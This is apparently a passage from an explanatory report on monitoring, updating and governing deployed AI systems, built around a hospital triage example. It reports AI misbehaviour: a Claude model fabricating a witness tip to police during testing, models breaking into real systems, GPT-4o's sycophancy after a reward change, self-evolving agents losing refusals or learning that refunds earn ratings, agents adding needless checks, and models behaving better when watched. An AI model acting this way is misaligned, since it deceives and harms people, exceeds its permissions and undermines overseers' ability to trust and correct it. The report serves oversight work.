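1. **Choose a quantity.** The hospital might choose the share of patients whose score disagrees with the panel's judgement.
2. **Set a baseline**, the value to expect when nothing is wrong. The hospital's own first months of use are usually a better source than the vendor's test, because they involve the same patients and nurses.
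3. **Sample cases.** The sample should be random. If nurses send the panel only the cases that looked odd to them, it will find too many errors.
4. **Compare** the sample with the baseline, allowing for chance.
5. **Raise an alarm** if the difference passes a limit. Staff should agree on the limit beforehand, since it is easy to explain away a bad figure after seeing it.
6. **Investigate.** More errors could mean different patients, a faulty blood-pressure cuff or a stricter doctor on the panel.
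7. **Act**, for instance by repairing the cuff, retraining the nurses or withdrawing the tool. The alarm is of little use unless the hospital has settled who must do this.

Whether a monitor raises an alarm can depend on which quantity it tracks. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false-positive rates and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, so a given score meant the same risk for everyone. On the same data, a monitor that tracked false-positive rates would have raised an alarm, and one that tracked calibration would not.

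Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to state each requirement as a constraint and then estimate the risk that the system is violating it. For the triage tool, someone would have to set a limit, such as missing no more than 2 percent of strokes. A monthly report would then give the probability that the true miss rate is above that limit, which is more informative for a manager than the month's raw count.

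### A test on inputs

The hospital can check some things without knowing whether any score was right. Suppose it takes the ages of 1,000 patients from the months when it set the baseline and of 1,000 patients who arrived this month. For every age, it works out what share of each group is no older than that. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two shares. If both groups come from the same population, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points will occur by chance only 5 percent of the time:

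1.36 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.061

After the nearby clinic closes, the share of patients aged 50 or under falls from 40 to 30 percent. This drop meets the test's 10-point threshold, so the test raises an alarm. It can do this within a month of the closure, before anyone knows how the new patients fared.

This test can raise an alarm even when the tool is making no more mistakes than before, because the tool may score older patients just as well as younger ones. The test also becomes oversensitive with large samples. With 100,000 patients in each group, a gap of 0.6 points sets it off, though a change that small will seldom matter.

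The test can also miss serious changes. It cannot detect concept drift, in which similar patients arrive but the right answer for them has changed. If the hospital tests inputs one by one, it also cannot detect a change in how they combine. For example, the number of old patients and the number with low blood pressure may both stay the same while more patients have both. Typed notes are harder to test because someone must first turn the text into numbers, and the test can detect only changes that those numbers capture.

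### A control chart on errors

To find out whether the tool is making more mistakes, the hospital needs labelled cases, meaning cases where it has the right answer. Suppose the panel reviews a random sample every week, and a later version of the tool normally gets 5 percent of patients wrong. Staff plot each week's error rate on a control chart, a graph with one line at the 5 percent baseline and another at the error rate that triggers an alarm. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s to detect machines going out of adjustment.

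The alarm line has to allow for luck in drawing the sample. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases. For 100 cases and a 5 percent error rate, it is

√(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.0218, or 2.18 percentage points.

An alarm line two standard errors above the baseline is therefore at 5 + 2 × 2.18 = 9.36 percent.

If the true error rate rises to 8 percent, the weekly figures will scatter around 8 percent, with a new standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92/100), or 2.71 points. The alarm line is then (9.36 − 8)/2.71 = 0.50 standard errors above the new average. The weekly figures roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), in which 31 percent of values lie above that point. The rise will therefore trigger no alarm in about two weeks out of three.

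| | 100 cases a week | 1,000 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the true rate is 5% | 2.18 points | 0.69 points |
| Alarm line | 9.36% | 6.38% |
| Standard error when the true rate is 8% | 2.71 points | 0.86 points |
| Alarm line compared with 8% | 0.50 standard errors above | 1.89 standard errors below |
| Chance of an alarm in a week at 8% | 31% | 97% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a week at 5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

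The false-alarm rate is the same in both columns because both lines are two standard errors above the baseline, and 2.3 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. (The normal curve is an approximation. An exact count for the smaller sample gives a 28 percent chance of catching the rise and a 2.8 percent chance of a false alarm.)

With a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent, weekly checks have a 70 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A hospital that tracked 20 quantities would get about 24 false alarms a year, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously. Moving the line to three standard errors makes false alarms rare, but the checks would then detect the rise in 86 percent of weeks instead of 97 percent with the larger sample, and in only about 10 percent with the smaller one.

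The better remedy is more labelled cases, but they cost money. If a doctor needs five minutes to review a case, reviewing 100 cases a week takes about 8 hours and reviewing 1,000 takes about 83. With only 100 cases a week, there is a 23 percent chance of no alarm for four weeks in a row. In that time, a department with 1,000 patients a week would make about 120 more errors than usual.

Staff can learn more from a small sample by also using the evidence from earlier weeks, which the simple chart ignores. In a cumulative sum chart, they subtract a reference number from each week's error count and add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero. With 100 cases a week, a sensible reference is 6.5, halfway between the 5 errors they expect and the 8 they want to catch. Weeks with 8, 9, 7, 9 and 8 errors would all stay below the simple chart's alarm line, but the running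 total would climb from 1.5 to 8.5. The hospital still has to choose the total that triggers an alarm, and a lower one will cause more false alarms.

Neither chart shows which patients the errors affect. Suppose 5 percent of patients are infants, and the error rate for infants jumps from 5 to 25 percent while everyone else's stays at 5 percent. The overall rate rises only to 6 percent, and even a weekly sample of 1,000 would reveal that less than a third of the time. A separate chart for infants would help, but the sample would include only about 50 of them each week. Managers can also miss a slow decline if they reset the baseline every January to the previous year's average, because each year's extra errors become part of the new baseline.

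### Right answers that arrive late or never

So far, the panel has supplied the right answer within a week. Many uses of AI have no such panel, and people learn the right answer only from later events. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. If the hospital counts a stroke as missed only when the patient returns within 30 days, its chart in June shows how the tool performed in May. The most recent weeks will also look better than they were, because some patients whose strokes were missed have not yet returned.

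Missing answers cause a different problem if they are more common for some errors than for others. Suppose the tool makes 80 errors among 1,000 patients. In 40 cases, it sent someone to a doctor too urgently, and the doctor noticed at once. In the other 40, it gave an urgent patient a low priority. Ten of these patients came back, but 30 went to another hospital or recovered on their own, so nobody recorded those errors. The hospital counts 50 errors, or 5 percent instead of 8, and the chart shows no change from the baseline. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the figure more precise, but it would still be too low.

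Researchers are therefore looking for ways to use fewer labels, as Rao and colleagues note. One option is for the panel to focus on the cases from which the hospital will learn most, for example patients with low scores, where errors would otherwise stay hidden. The panel can review these patients at a higher rate, as long as it picks them at random and the hospital corrects for the higher rate when it calculates the overall figure.

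### Outcomes that the system has altered

Even complete and timely records can mislead the hospital if the tool's scores led doctors to prevent the outcome. A panel can avoid this by using only the information available on arrival to judge whether each patient needed a doctor quickly. The panel should not see the tool's score either, in case it sways their judgement.

The hospital can use the panel to check whether the scores are right, but not whether patients are better off. To measure that, it could have nurses work without the tool on randomly chosen days and compare patient outcomes with those on other days. This is easy to justify while doctors do not know whether the tool helps, but much harder once they have good reason to think it does.

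Responding to alarms also affects the data. One workshop participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when monitoring and intervention are more tightly linked. If the hospital responds to an alarm by putting a second nurse on the triage desk, fewer patients will be harmed, and managers may conclude that the tool is working properly again when the nurses are making up for its faults. Staff should therefore mark every intervention on the chart and measure the tool's scores separately from the final decisions.

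### Open-ended outputs

Evaluators can compare a triage score with the panel's, but the score's written explanation, like a chatbot's advice, can be good or bad in many ways. To judge this text, they need a written standard, such as "mentions every abnormal reading and invents none", and people who can apply it consistently. The model may also answer the same question differently a second time, so one reply is only a sample of what it might have written.

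People cannot read millions of replies, so developers often use another language model to grade them, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose the grader correctly marks 90 percent of bad explanations as bad but also marks 5 percent of good ones as bad. If 5 percent of explanations are bad, it will mark 9.25 percent as bad, and more than half of those will be good. If the true share rises to 8 percent, it will mark 11.8 percent as bad. The increase is still visible, but it measures about 2.5 points instead of 3.

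A bigger worry is that the grader can change. If its vendor replaces it with a stricter version, the chart will show a rise in bad explanations even though the triage tool has not changed. The hospital can guard against this by keeping the grader's version fixed and having people regularly mark some of the same explanations. This also partly answers the question Vadlamani and colleagues raise of who audits AI auditors.

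Monitoring is even harder when AI agents carry out long tasks, because a model may behave better when it can tell that someone is watching. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Privacy

The most informative records are often the most sensitive. Someone has to read notes about patients' illnesses to learn why the triage tool fails some of them, and the hospital has to record each patient's language to check whether the tool treats language groups equally. Removing names may not be enough to protect patients, because the time of a visit and a few details can identify a person. Logs also expose staff to scrutiny. If managers can see how often each nurse overrules the tool, nurses may start accepting scores they doubt, and the overrule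 rate will no longer reflect their judgment.

Anthropic developed a tool called Clio to study how people use its Claude chatbot without having analysts read their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, and the language model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups that come from too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can see, for instance, what share of conversations is about job applications.

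Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and fine detail. The developers also say that the tool cannot establish for certain what users intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. The trade-off matters most for rare harms. If four parents in a month get the same dangerous advice about an infant's fever, the minimum group size that protects their privacy may also hide the pattern. A developer that relies on such summaries therefore still needs a way for people to report individual cases.

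Rao and colleagues mention a study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and others that also publishes only aggregated findings. Other monitoring tools stay inside the organisation that uses them. This suits a hospital that is not allowed to send notes to a vendor, but it does not stop misuse by the hospital's own staff.

Differential privacy replaces a rule about group sizes with a mathematical guarantee. Before publishing a count, the analyst adds enough random noise that adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and a standard method moves the count up or down by about 10 on average, if each person is counted once. That hardly affects a count of 5,000 job applicants, but it makes a count of four parents meaningless.

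### Recording an event and noticing it

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for people with information about the case. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

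Anthropic and the police both had a record of the tip the whole time. Anthropic came across it in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it after Anthropic's call, among the tips stored by their website, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept a fabricated witness's tip from the investigators, but also made anyone less likely to ask where the tip had come from.

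Both had therefore collected the data, but nothing had alerted a person to it. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or sign in to accounts, type in personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out sending forms in general. A monitor that checked for breaches of these instructions would have caught the tip only if it classified a false statement to the police as destructive.

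A control chart would not have helped either, since one false tip among thousands of harmless tasks barely changes an average. An alarm for events like this has to go off at the first case. A simple rule could hold back every form a model tries to send to an outside website until someone has reviewed it. That would slow the testing, and the reviewers might grow careless if nearly all the forms were harmless.

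Finding an incident that nobody noticed at the time can require searching a very large number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search over the summer for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

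Anthropic published that result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it noticed the police tip. It considers the tip and similar cases much less severe than the break-ins (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026), so the scan could have worked as intended and still missed the tip. The time between an event and its discovery is also worth monitoring. It was 72 days for the tip and around seven months for the January break-in, and in both cases the evidence was already in Anthropic's files.

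## Updating a system and the faults that updates introduce

If an alarm turns out to be real, the hospital will often want a new version of the triage tool. The update may fix the fault behind the alarm, but it can also introduce a regression, a fault in something that worked before. The kind of regression depends on what the update changes.

### What each kind of update changes

Recalibration is the mildest kind of update because it adjusts a model's risk percentages without changing how it ranks patients, but it can still make the predictions worse for some of them. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated. Suppose such a model gives a group of patients a 10 percent risk. Four fifths of them are now vaccinated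 and have a 2 percent risk, while the rest still have a 10 percent risk. The average is 3.6 percent, so the recalibrated model gives everyone 3.6 percent. It now predicts the right number of deaths, but it puts the risk for unvaccinated patients, which it used to get right, at about a third of the true value. To avoid this, the developer has to retrain the model with vaccination as an input.

Retraining replaces the model's parameters. A vendor that retrains on a schedule must decide how far back the training records should go. In a department with 1,000 patients a week, a type of poisoning seen in one patient in 2,000 will appear about 26 times in a year of records but only about four times in two months. A shorter period reflects current conditions better, but the model may get worse at rare cases. Retraining can also go wrong when there is a feedback loop, because the old version's behavior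 has partly shaped the new records.

The vendor can instead retrain when an alarm detects drift. The model then spends less time out of date, but the vendor has few records from the new conditions to train on. The alarm may also be false or reflect a passing event such as a flu outbreak, and the unnecessary update that follows can introduce a fault.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as notes from a children's hospital. It costs far less than training a new model, but it can damage abilities that the new examples do not cover.

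An edit to the instructions or filters may affect cases it wasn't meant for. If someone adds "take chest pain seriously" after a missed heart attack, the model may also move people with bruised ribs up the queue. A filter that blocks text about self-harm may suit a public chatbot, but in the triage tool it could leave a nurse without a score for a patient who has taken an overdose.

A stored memory can become wrong with age. For example, a note from March that a patient is not pregnant may no longer be true. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested four language models and six memory agents on information that changed over weeks and months. The models often reused obsolete information, and the memory agents did only slightly better. An agent can rely on an outdated memory and still give the right answer, so the test deducts points for the reliance itself.

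An agent may also write its own tools or revise its own procedures as it works, so that no person chooses the update.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in a model's performance on earlier tasks after it has trained on later ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the finding to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on neural networks. A network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so changing them to reduce the error on new examples can worsen its performance on earlier tasks. In language models, fine-tuning on a narrow subject can reduce general knowledge and reasoning, according to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025).

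A model with a single parameter, θ, shows the problem. Suppose its error is θ² on adults and (θ − 1)² on infants. It starts at θ = 0, which is perfect for adults. Fine-tuning on infants alone moves it to θ = 1, which is perfect for infants and as bad for adults as the old version was for infants. To limit the damage, the developer can add a penalty for moving away from the old value, and minimise

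(θ − 1)² + λθ²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the best value of θ is 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | θ | Error on infants | Error on adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (gaining new ones). It is less severe in a large model, because many parameters matter little to the old tasks. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, make this precise for a model that starts at a best point for its old tasks. If g is the slope of the error on the new task and η a small step size, an ordinary training step raises the error on the old tasks by about

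½η² gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply the old error curves in each direction. The model can therefore move a long way in directions where the old error is flat, but a short move in a sensitive direction does damage.

Developers can also mix old examples into the new training data, which is called replay, or freeze most of the network and train only the last layers. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) points out that freezing most of the network severely limits what the model can learn. All of these methods involve guessing which old abilities will still matter.

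Storing new facts in an external memory does not change the model's parameters, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this only moves the trade-off to the memory. An agent that saves everything fills its memory with duplicates and contradictions, while one that saves little may miss a change.

### Evidence from Toronto that updating helps

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on records up to 2018, then simulated its daily use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

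A detector compared the model's outputs for patients in the latest 14 days with those for earlier patients, so it did not need data on which patients had died. A model that the researchers updated when the detector found a shift did better than one they updated at fixed intervals and one they never updated.

Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC difference of 0.44 (P = 0.007) between the updated and locked models during the pandemic. This is unlikely to be a simple difference between two AUROCs. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the diagnosis groups with reported figures. If the updated model scored 0.87, a difference of 0.44 would put the locked model at 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The figure may be a misprint or use another scale. The study therefore supports the claim that updating helped, but gives no usable estimate of how much.

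The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, which allows only about four updates in the simulated period. The researchers tried many settings, apparently on that same period, so the best setting may do less well elsewhere. The simulation also left out doctors' reactions to the predictions.

Subasri and colleagues also found limits to updating. Training for longer at each update caused catastrophic forgetting and also overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training records. When they fine-tuned the model on more and more data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at academic ones. Not every change in hospital practice called for an update. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage without causing a detectable shift, but after another changed how often it ran a different heart test, the AUROC for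 patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26.

### An update that fixes 60 cases and breaks 40

Suppose the triage tool scores 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. A new version fixes 60 of the 100 wrong scores but gets 40 of the other 900 wrong, so it scores 920 correctly. The vendor can truthfully advertise an improvement, but the nurses may now make more mistakes.

The nurses have learned where the old version fails. For example, it underrates patients on beta blockers, drugs that keep the pulse slow even in an emergency. Suppose this knowledge lets them correct 80 of the 100 wrong scores. After the update, they still correct 32 of the 40 old errors that remain, but they miss all 40 new errors because they do not expect them. They may also keep overruling the tool in cases it now gets right, which does no harm here if their own judgement in those cases is sound.

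| | Old version | New version: fixes 60, breaks 40 | Alternative: fixes 20, breaks none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 900 | 920 | 920 |
| Tool is wrong and nurses correct it | 80 | 32 | 64 |
| Tool is wrong and nurses miss it | 20 | 48 | 16 |
| Final decision is right | 980 | 952 | 984 |

The more accurate tool leads to more than twice as many wrong decisions, while an equally accurate alternative would have reduced them. The nurses could eventually learn the new version's weaknesses. If they learned to catch four fifths of all its errors, they would also reach 984. But if the vendor replaces the tool every month, they may never have enough time to learn each version's weaknesses.

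Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem with human participants and found that a person and an AI could perform worse together after the AI became more accurate. They call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the previous version. In experiments on three high-stakes classification tasks, standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates, because ordinary training does not discourage a model from replacing old errors with new ones.

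Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors during retraining. Suppose the vendor counts each new error twice. The version with 920 correct scores has 80 errors, 40 of them new, for a total of 120. Another candidate that fixes 25 cases and breaks 10 gets only 915 right, but its total is 85 + 10 = 95, so the vendor chooses it. With the same nurses, it would lead to 975 correct decisions at first, far more than 952 but still slightly fewer than without an update. The penalty lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. It is most useful when people check the outputs, and less useful when they accept every score or the system acts alone.

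### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score a model's responses during training so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

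A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the same scores make the flattering answer win, 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it partly counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model's training had just rewarded.

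The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

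OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain even subtle updates and their known limitations to users. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the incident, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

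### Agents that change themselves

OpenAI's staff could at least compare two versions and decide whether to release the new one, but some agents change as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent stateful if it keeps memories or other records from one turn to the next, and self-evolving if it updates things like its own memory, skills or rules while it runs.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such updates make agents less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4 percent of harmful coding requests before this, but only 54.4 percent with the strategies in its memory. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

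In another experiment, a program searched for a procedure that would improve a different agent's coding results. It found a seemingly harmless one, in which the agent writes three answers and combines them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, so it could select working malicious code over a harmless imitation. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent.

Memory can also cause a sudden failure. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed with no gradual decline to warn anyone monitoring it. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds earn high ratings.

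Shao and colleagues also tested agents built on eight models by having them create tools and then reuse them where security mattered. On average, 65.5 percent of the cases were unsafe, ranging from 56 to 76 percent. The experiment did not compare these agents with agents that didn't reuse tools, so it shows that agents often write or use tools carelessly but does not show that self-evolution made them more careless.

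Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

#### Harmless memories and unsafe behaviour

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents built on seven models, although the agents had learned only from harmless tasks and their parameters never changed. The table shows how much more often the agents carried out harmful requests after building up a memory.

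| Test | Rise in successful harmful requests, across the seven models |
|---|---|
| BrowserART (web tasks) | 6–14 percentage points |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | 2–7 points |
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 3–12 points |

The researchers also checked whether longer inputs alone could explain the effect. On BrowserART, an agent built on GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful requests without memory, 51 percent with it, and 38 percent with extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories. So the content of the memories mattered. They described how to complete tasks, but seldom when to decline them.

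Part of the rise came from agents becoming more competent rather than more willing to do harm. In the household tests, 18 to 39 percent of the new failures, depending on the model, occurred mainly because a memory had helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously bungled. These failures still endanger the public, but a developer would need a different remedy for them.

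No model returned to its starting level of safety as the agents gained more experience. Adding memories of refusals reduced harmful behaviour but made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

#### Does the learning pay off?

Yu and colleagues let agents revise their procedures to handle difficult airline, retail and telecom tasks, then tested them on simple tasks as well. Some agents were free to make any change, while others also received reminders of what had made their original procedures work. With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, the agents with reminders scored 52.8 percent on simple tasks, against 41.8 percent for those without. They also scored higher on the difficult tasks, by 33.4 to 23.9 percent, so keeping old abilities did not weaken new ones. The agents without reminders had kept adding checks until their procedures rejected valid actions. The test sets look small, however, since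 the airline scores on simple tasks, 57.1 and 64.3 percent, match 8 and 9 correct out of 14.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents benefit from experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It should need fewer searches as it learns the labels, but halfway through the database changes and some of its knowledge becomes wrong. The researchers compare each agent's score with what the same agent achieves when it starts every question afresh:

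gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has achieved 15 of a possible 60 points of improvement, a gain of 25 percent. The best system across six subjects, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept its full work history in context, gained 25.4 percent. A system that kept notes with the same model gained 18.2 percent, and the most expensive memory system gained only 8.6 percent. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Newer models may learn better, but developers should not assume that adding a memory system will help, especially when it also brings safety risks.

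### Is a changing system a moving target?

One objection to continuous updating is that nobody can trust a system that keeps changing, because every finding about it describes a version no longer in use. The objection is strongest when changes are frequent. If the triage tool changes every night and doctors can review 100 cases a week, the hospital has about 14 reviewed cases for each version. At a 5 percent error rate, it can expect fewer than one error among them, which is far too few to tell a good version from a bad one. If the tool changes once a year, doctors can review about 5,200 cases per version.

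Two identical copies of a self-evolving agent can become different systems because they have done different work. *PATH-Bench* (2026) therefore tests agents after different sequences of tasks, including some chosen because earlier tasks should help or hinder later ones. Such tests can show how sensitive an agent is to its history, but they cannot cover every history it might have.

Findings about a system go out of date even if the system is never updated. A COVID-19 model built before vaccination would have become dangerously wrong if left unchanged, and leaving software alone also leaves its known faults in place. Hospitals may pay too little attention to this gradual loss of accuracy. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a trade report from DHInsights, describes thorough reviews before a tool goes into use but doubts about who checks it 18 months later. An advantage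 of a fixed model is that, if its performance falls, the hospital can rule out a change in the model and look for the cause elsewhere.

Some evidence can remain relevant after an update, such as how often a vendor's past updates caused serious regressions and how quickly the vendor repaired them. But even a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 20 updates without a serious regression, the vendor can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of one is below about 14 percent per update, and only if future updates resemble past ones.

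The objection is therefore a good argument against changing a system faster than anyone can test it, but not against updating it at all. The hospital could base the pace of updates on how many cases its doctors can review, and block automatic changes to some rules, such as when the tool must call a doctor.

### Regression tests, staged release, pinning and rollback

A regression test runs a new version on cases that the old one handled correctly. It would reveal the 40 broken cases hidden by the rise from 900 to 920, and it helps show whether the improvement is real. With 60 cases fixed and 40 broken, the net gain is 20 and its standard error is about √(60 + 40) = 10, so the gain is only two standard errors above zero and could just about be luck. An update that fixed 20 cases and broke none would have the same net gain with a standard error of about 4.5, which is much stronger evidence of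 a real improvement. But a regression test covers only what someone thought to include, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

In a staged release, the vendor gives the new version to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but rare faults may not appear before the wider release. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has only about a 10 percent chance of including an affected patient. Staging also depends on measuring the right thing, as OpenAI's A/B test shows. A hospital can reduce the risk further by having the new version score patients in the background while nurses see only the old version's scores. This protects patients during the trial, but the hospital learns nothing about how nurses will react to the new version.

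Version pinning lets a customer stay on a named version until it chooses to move. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a similar option to defer or decline updates, along with a list of changes. Pinning would give the hospital time to test a new version and tell nurses where it differs. If the hospital waits too long, it keeps old faults and an ageing model. Pinning the model does not freeze its instructions, filters or data sources. The hospital can also only defer an update it knows about, and DHInsights reports that AI features which vendors switch on inside existing business software do not go through the committees that review new AI products.

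Rollback restores an earlier version of a system. It works only if someone has kept everything that version needs, including its instructions and data connections, and has practised restoring it. OpenAI's quick edit to GPT-4o's instructions was useful because the full rollback took a day. Rollback cannot undo the effects of advice people have already followed, and nurses who have got used to the new version may have to relearn the old one's weaknesses.

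Self-evolving agents are harder to roll back, because restoring the model leaves their memories and tools in place. The operator of the customer service agent could restore its memory from round 50, before the refund, but that would also erase anything useful the agent had learned since. Deleting only the memory of the refund would preserve the rest, but the agent might have copied the lesson into a general rule. To find such copies, the operator needs a record of which memories and rules came from which events, and the agent has to start keeping that record before anything goes wrong.

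## Who is responsible for keeping a system safe over time

Undoing a bad update requires someone who notices the fault, someone with the authority to withdraw the new version, and someone who has kept the old one. For the triage tool, these may be a nurse, a hospital manager and an engineer at the vendor, and each may know things that the other two don't. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long had to manage work divided like this, and researchers are now trying out those industries' methods on AI.

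### Safety as a problem of control

From the 1940s, safety engineers mostly analysed accidents as chains of events, in which one failure, such as a broken part or a human mistake, leads to the next. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson proposed an alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). As Rismani, Dobbe and Moon explain in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how people, technology and their surroundings interact. An accident can therefore happen even when every part works to specification. Suppose the triage tool withholds a score when it is uncertain, and the waiting list puts patients with scores first. Both work as their designers intended, but a patient too unusual to score goes to the bottom of the list.

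In this model, accidents result from inadequate control. A controller is a person, organisation or program that can affect what something else does. It takes control actions, receives feedback on the results, and relies on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A thermostat switches the heating on and off, and its process model is the last temperature reading. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the reading will be too high and the thermostat will leave the heating off while the house gets cold, even though no part of the thermostat has failed.

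Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such problems in advance. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a breach of privacy, and the hazards that could lead to them. They also draw a boundary around what someone in the system can control.
2. They arrange the controllers in a hierarchy, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
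3. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, or to leave it out.
4. They work out how that could come about, for instance through missing feedback or a wrong process model, and write requirements to prevent it.

### A triage tool with four controllers

A hazard exists when nobody recognises that a patient is urgent. It can lead to a loss, depending on conditions such as the length of the queue. Four controllers can help prevent the hazard: the regulator can order the tool withdrawn, the vendor can change the model, the hospital sets the rules for using the tool, and clinicians decide whom to see. STPA distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the table gives an example of each.

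| How the action is unsafe | Example | What the controller sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A nurse does not overrule a score that is too low | This patient and this score | How often the tool is wrong about similar patients |
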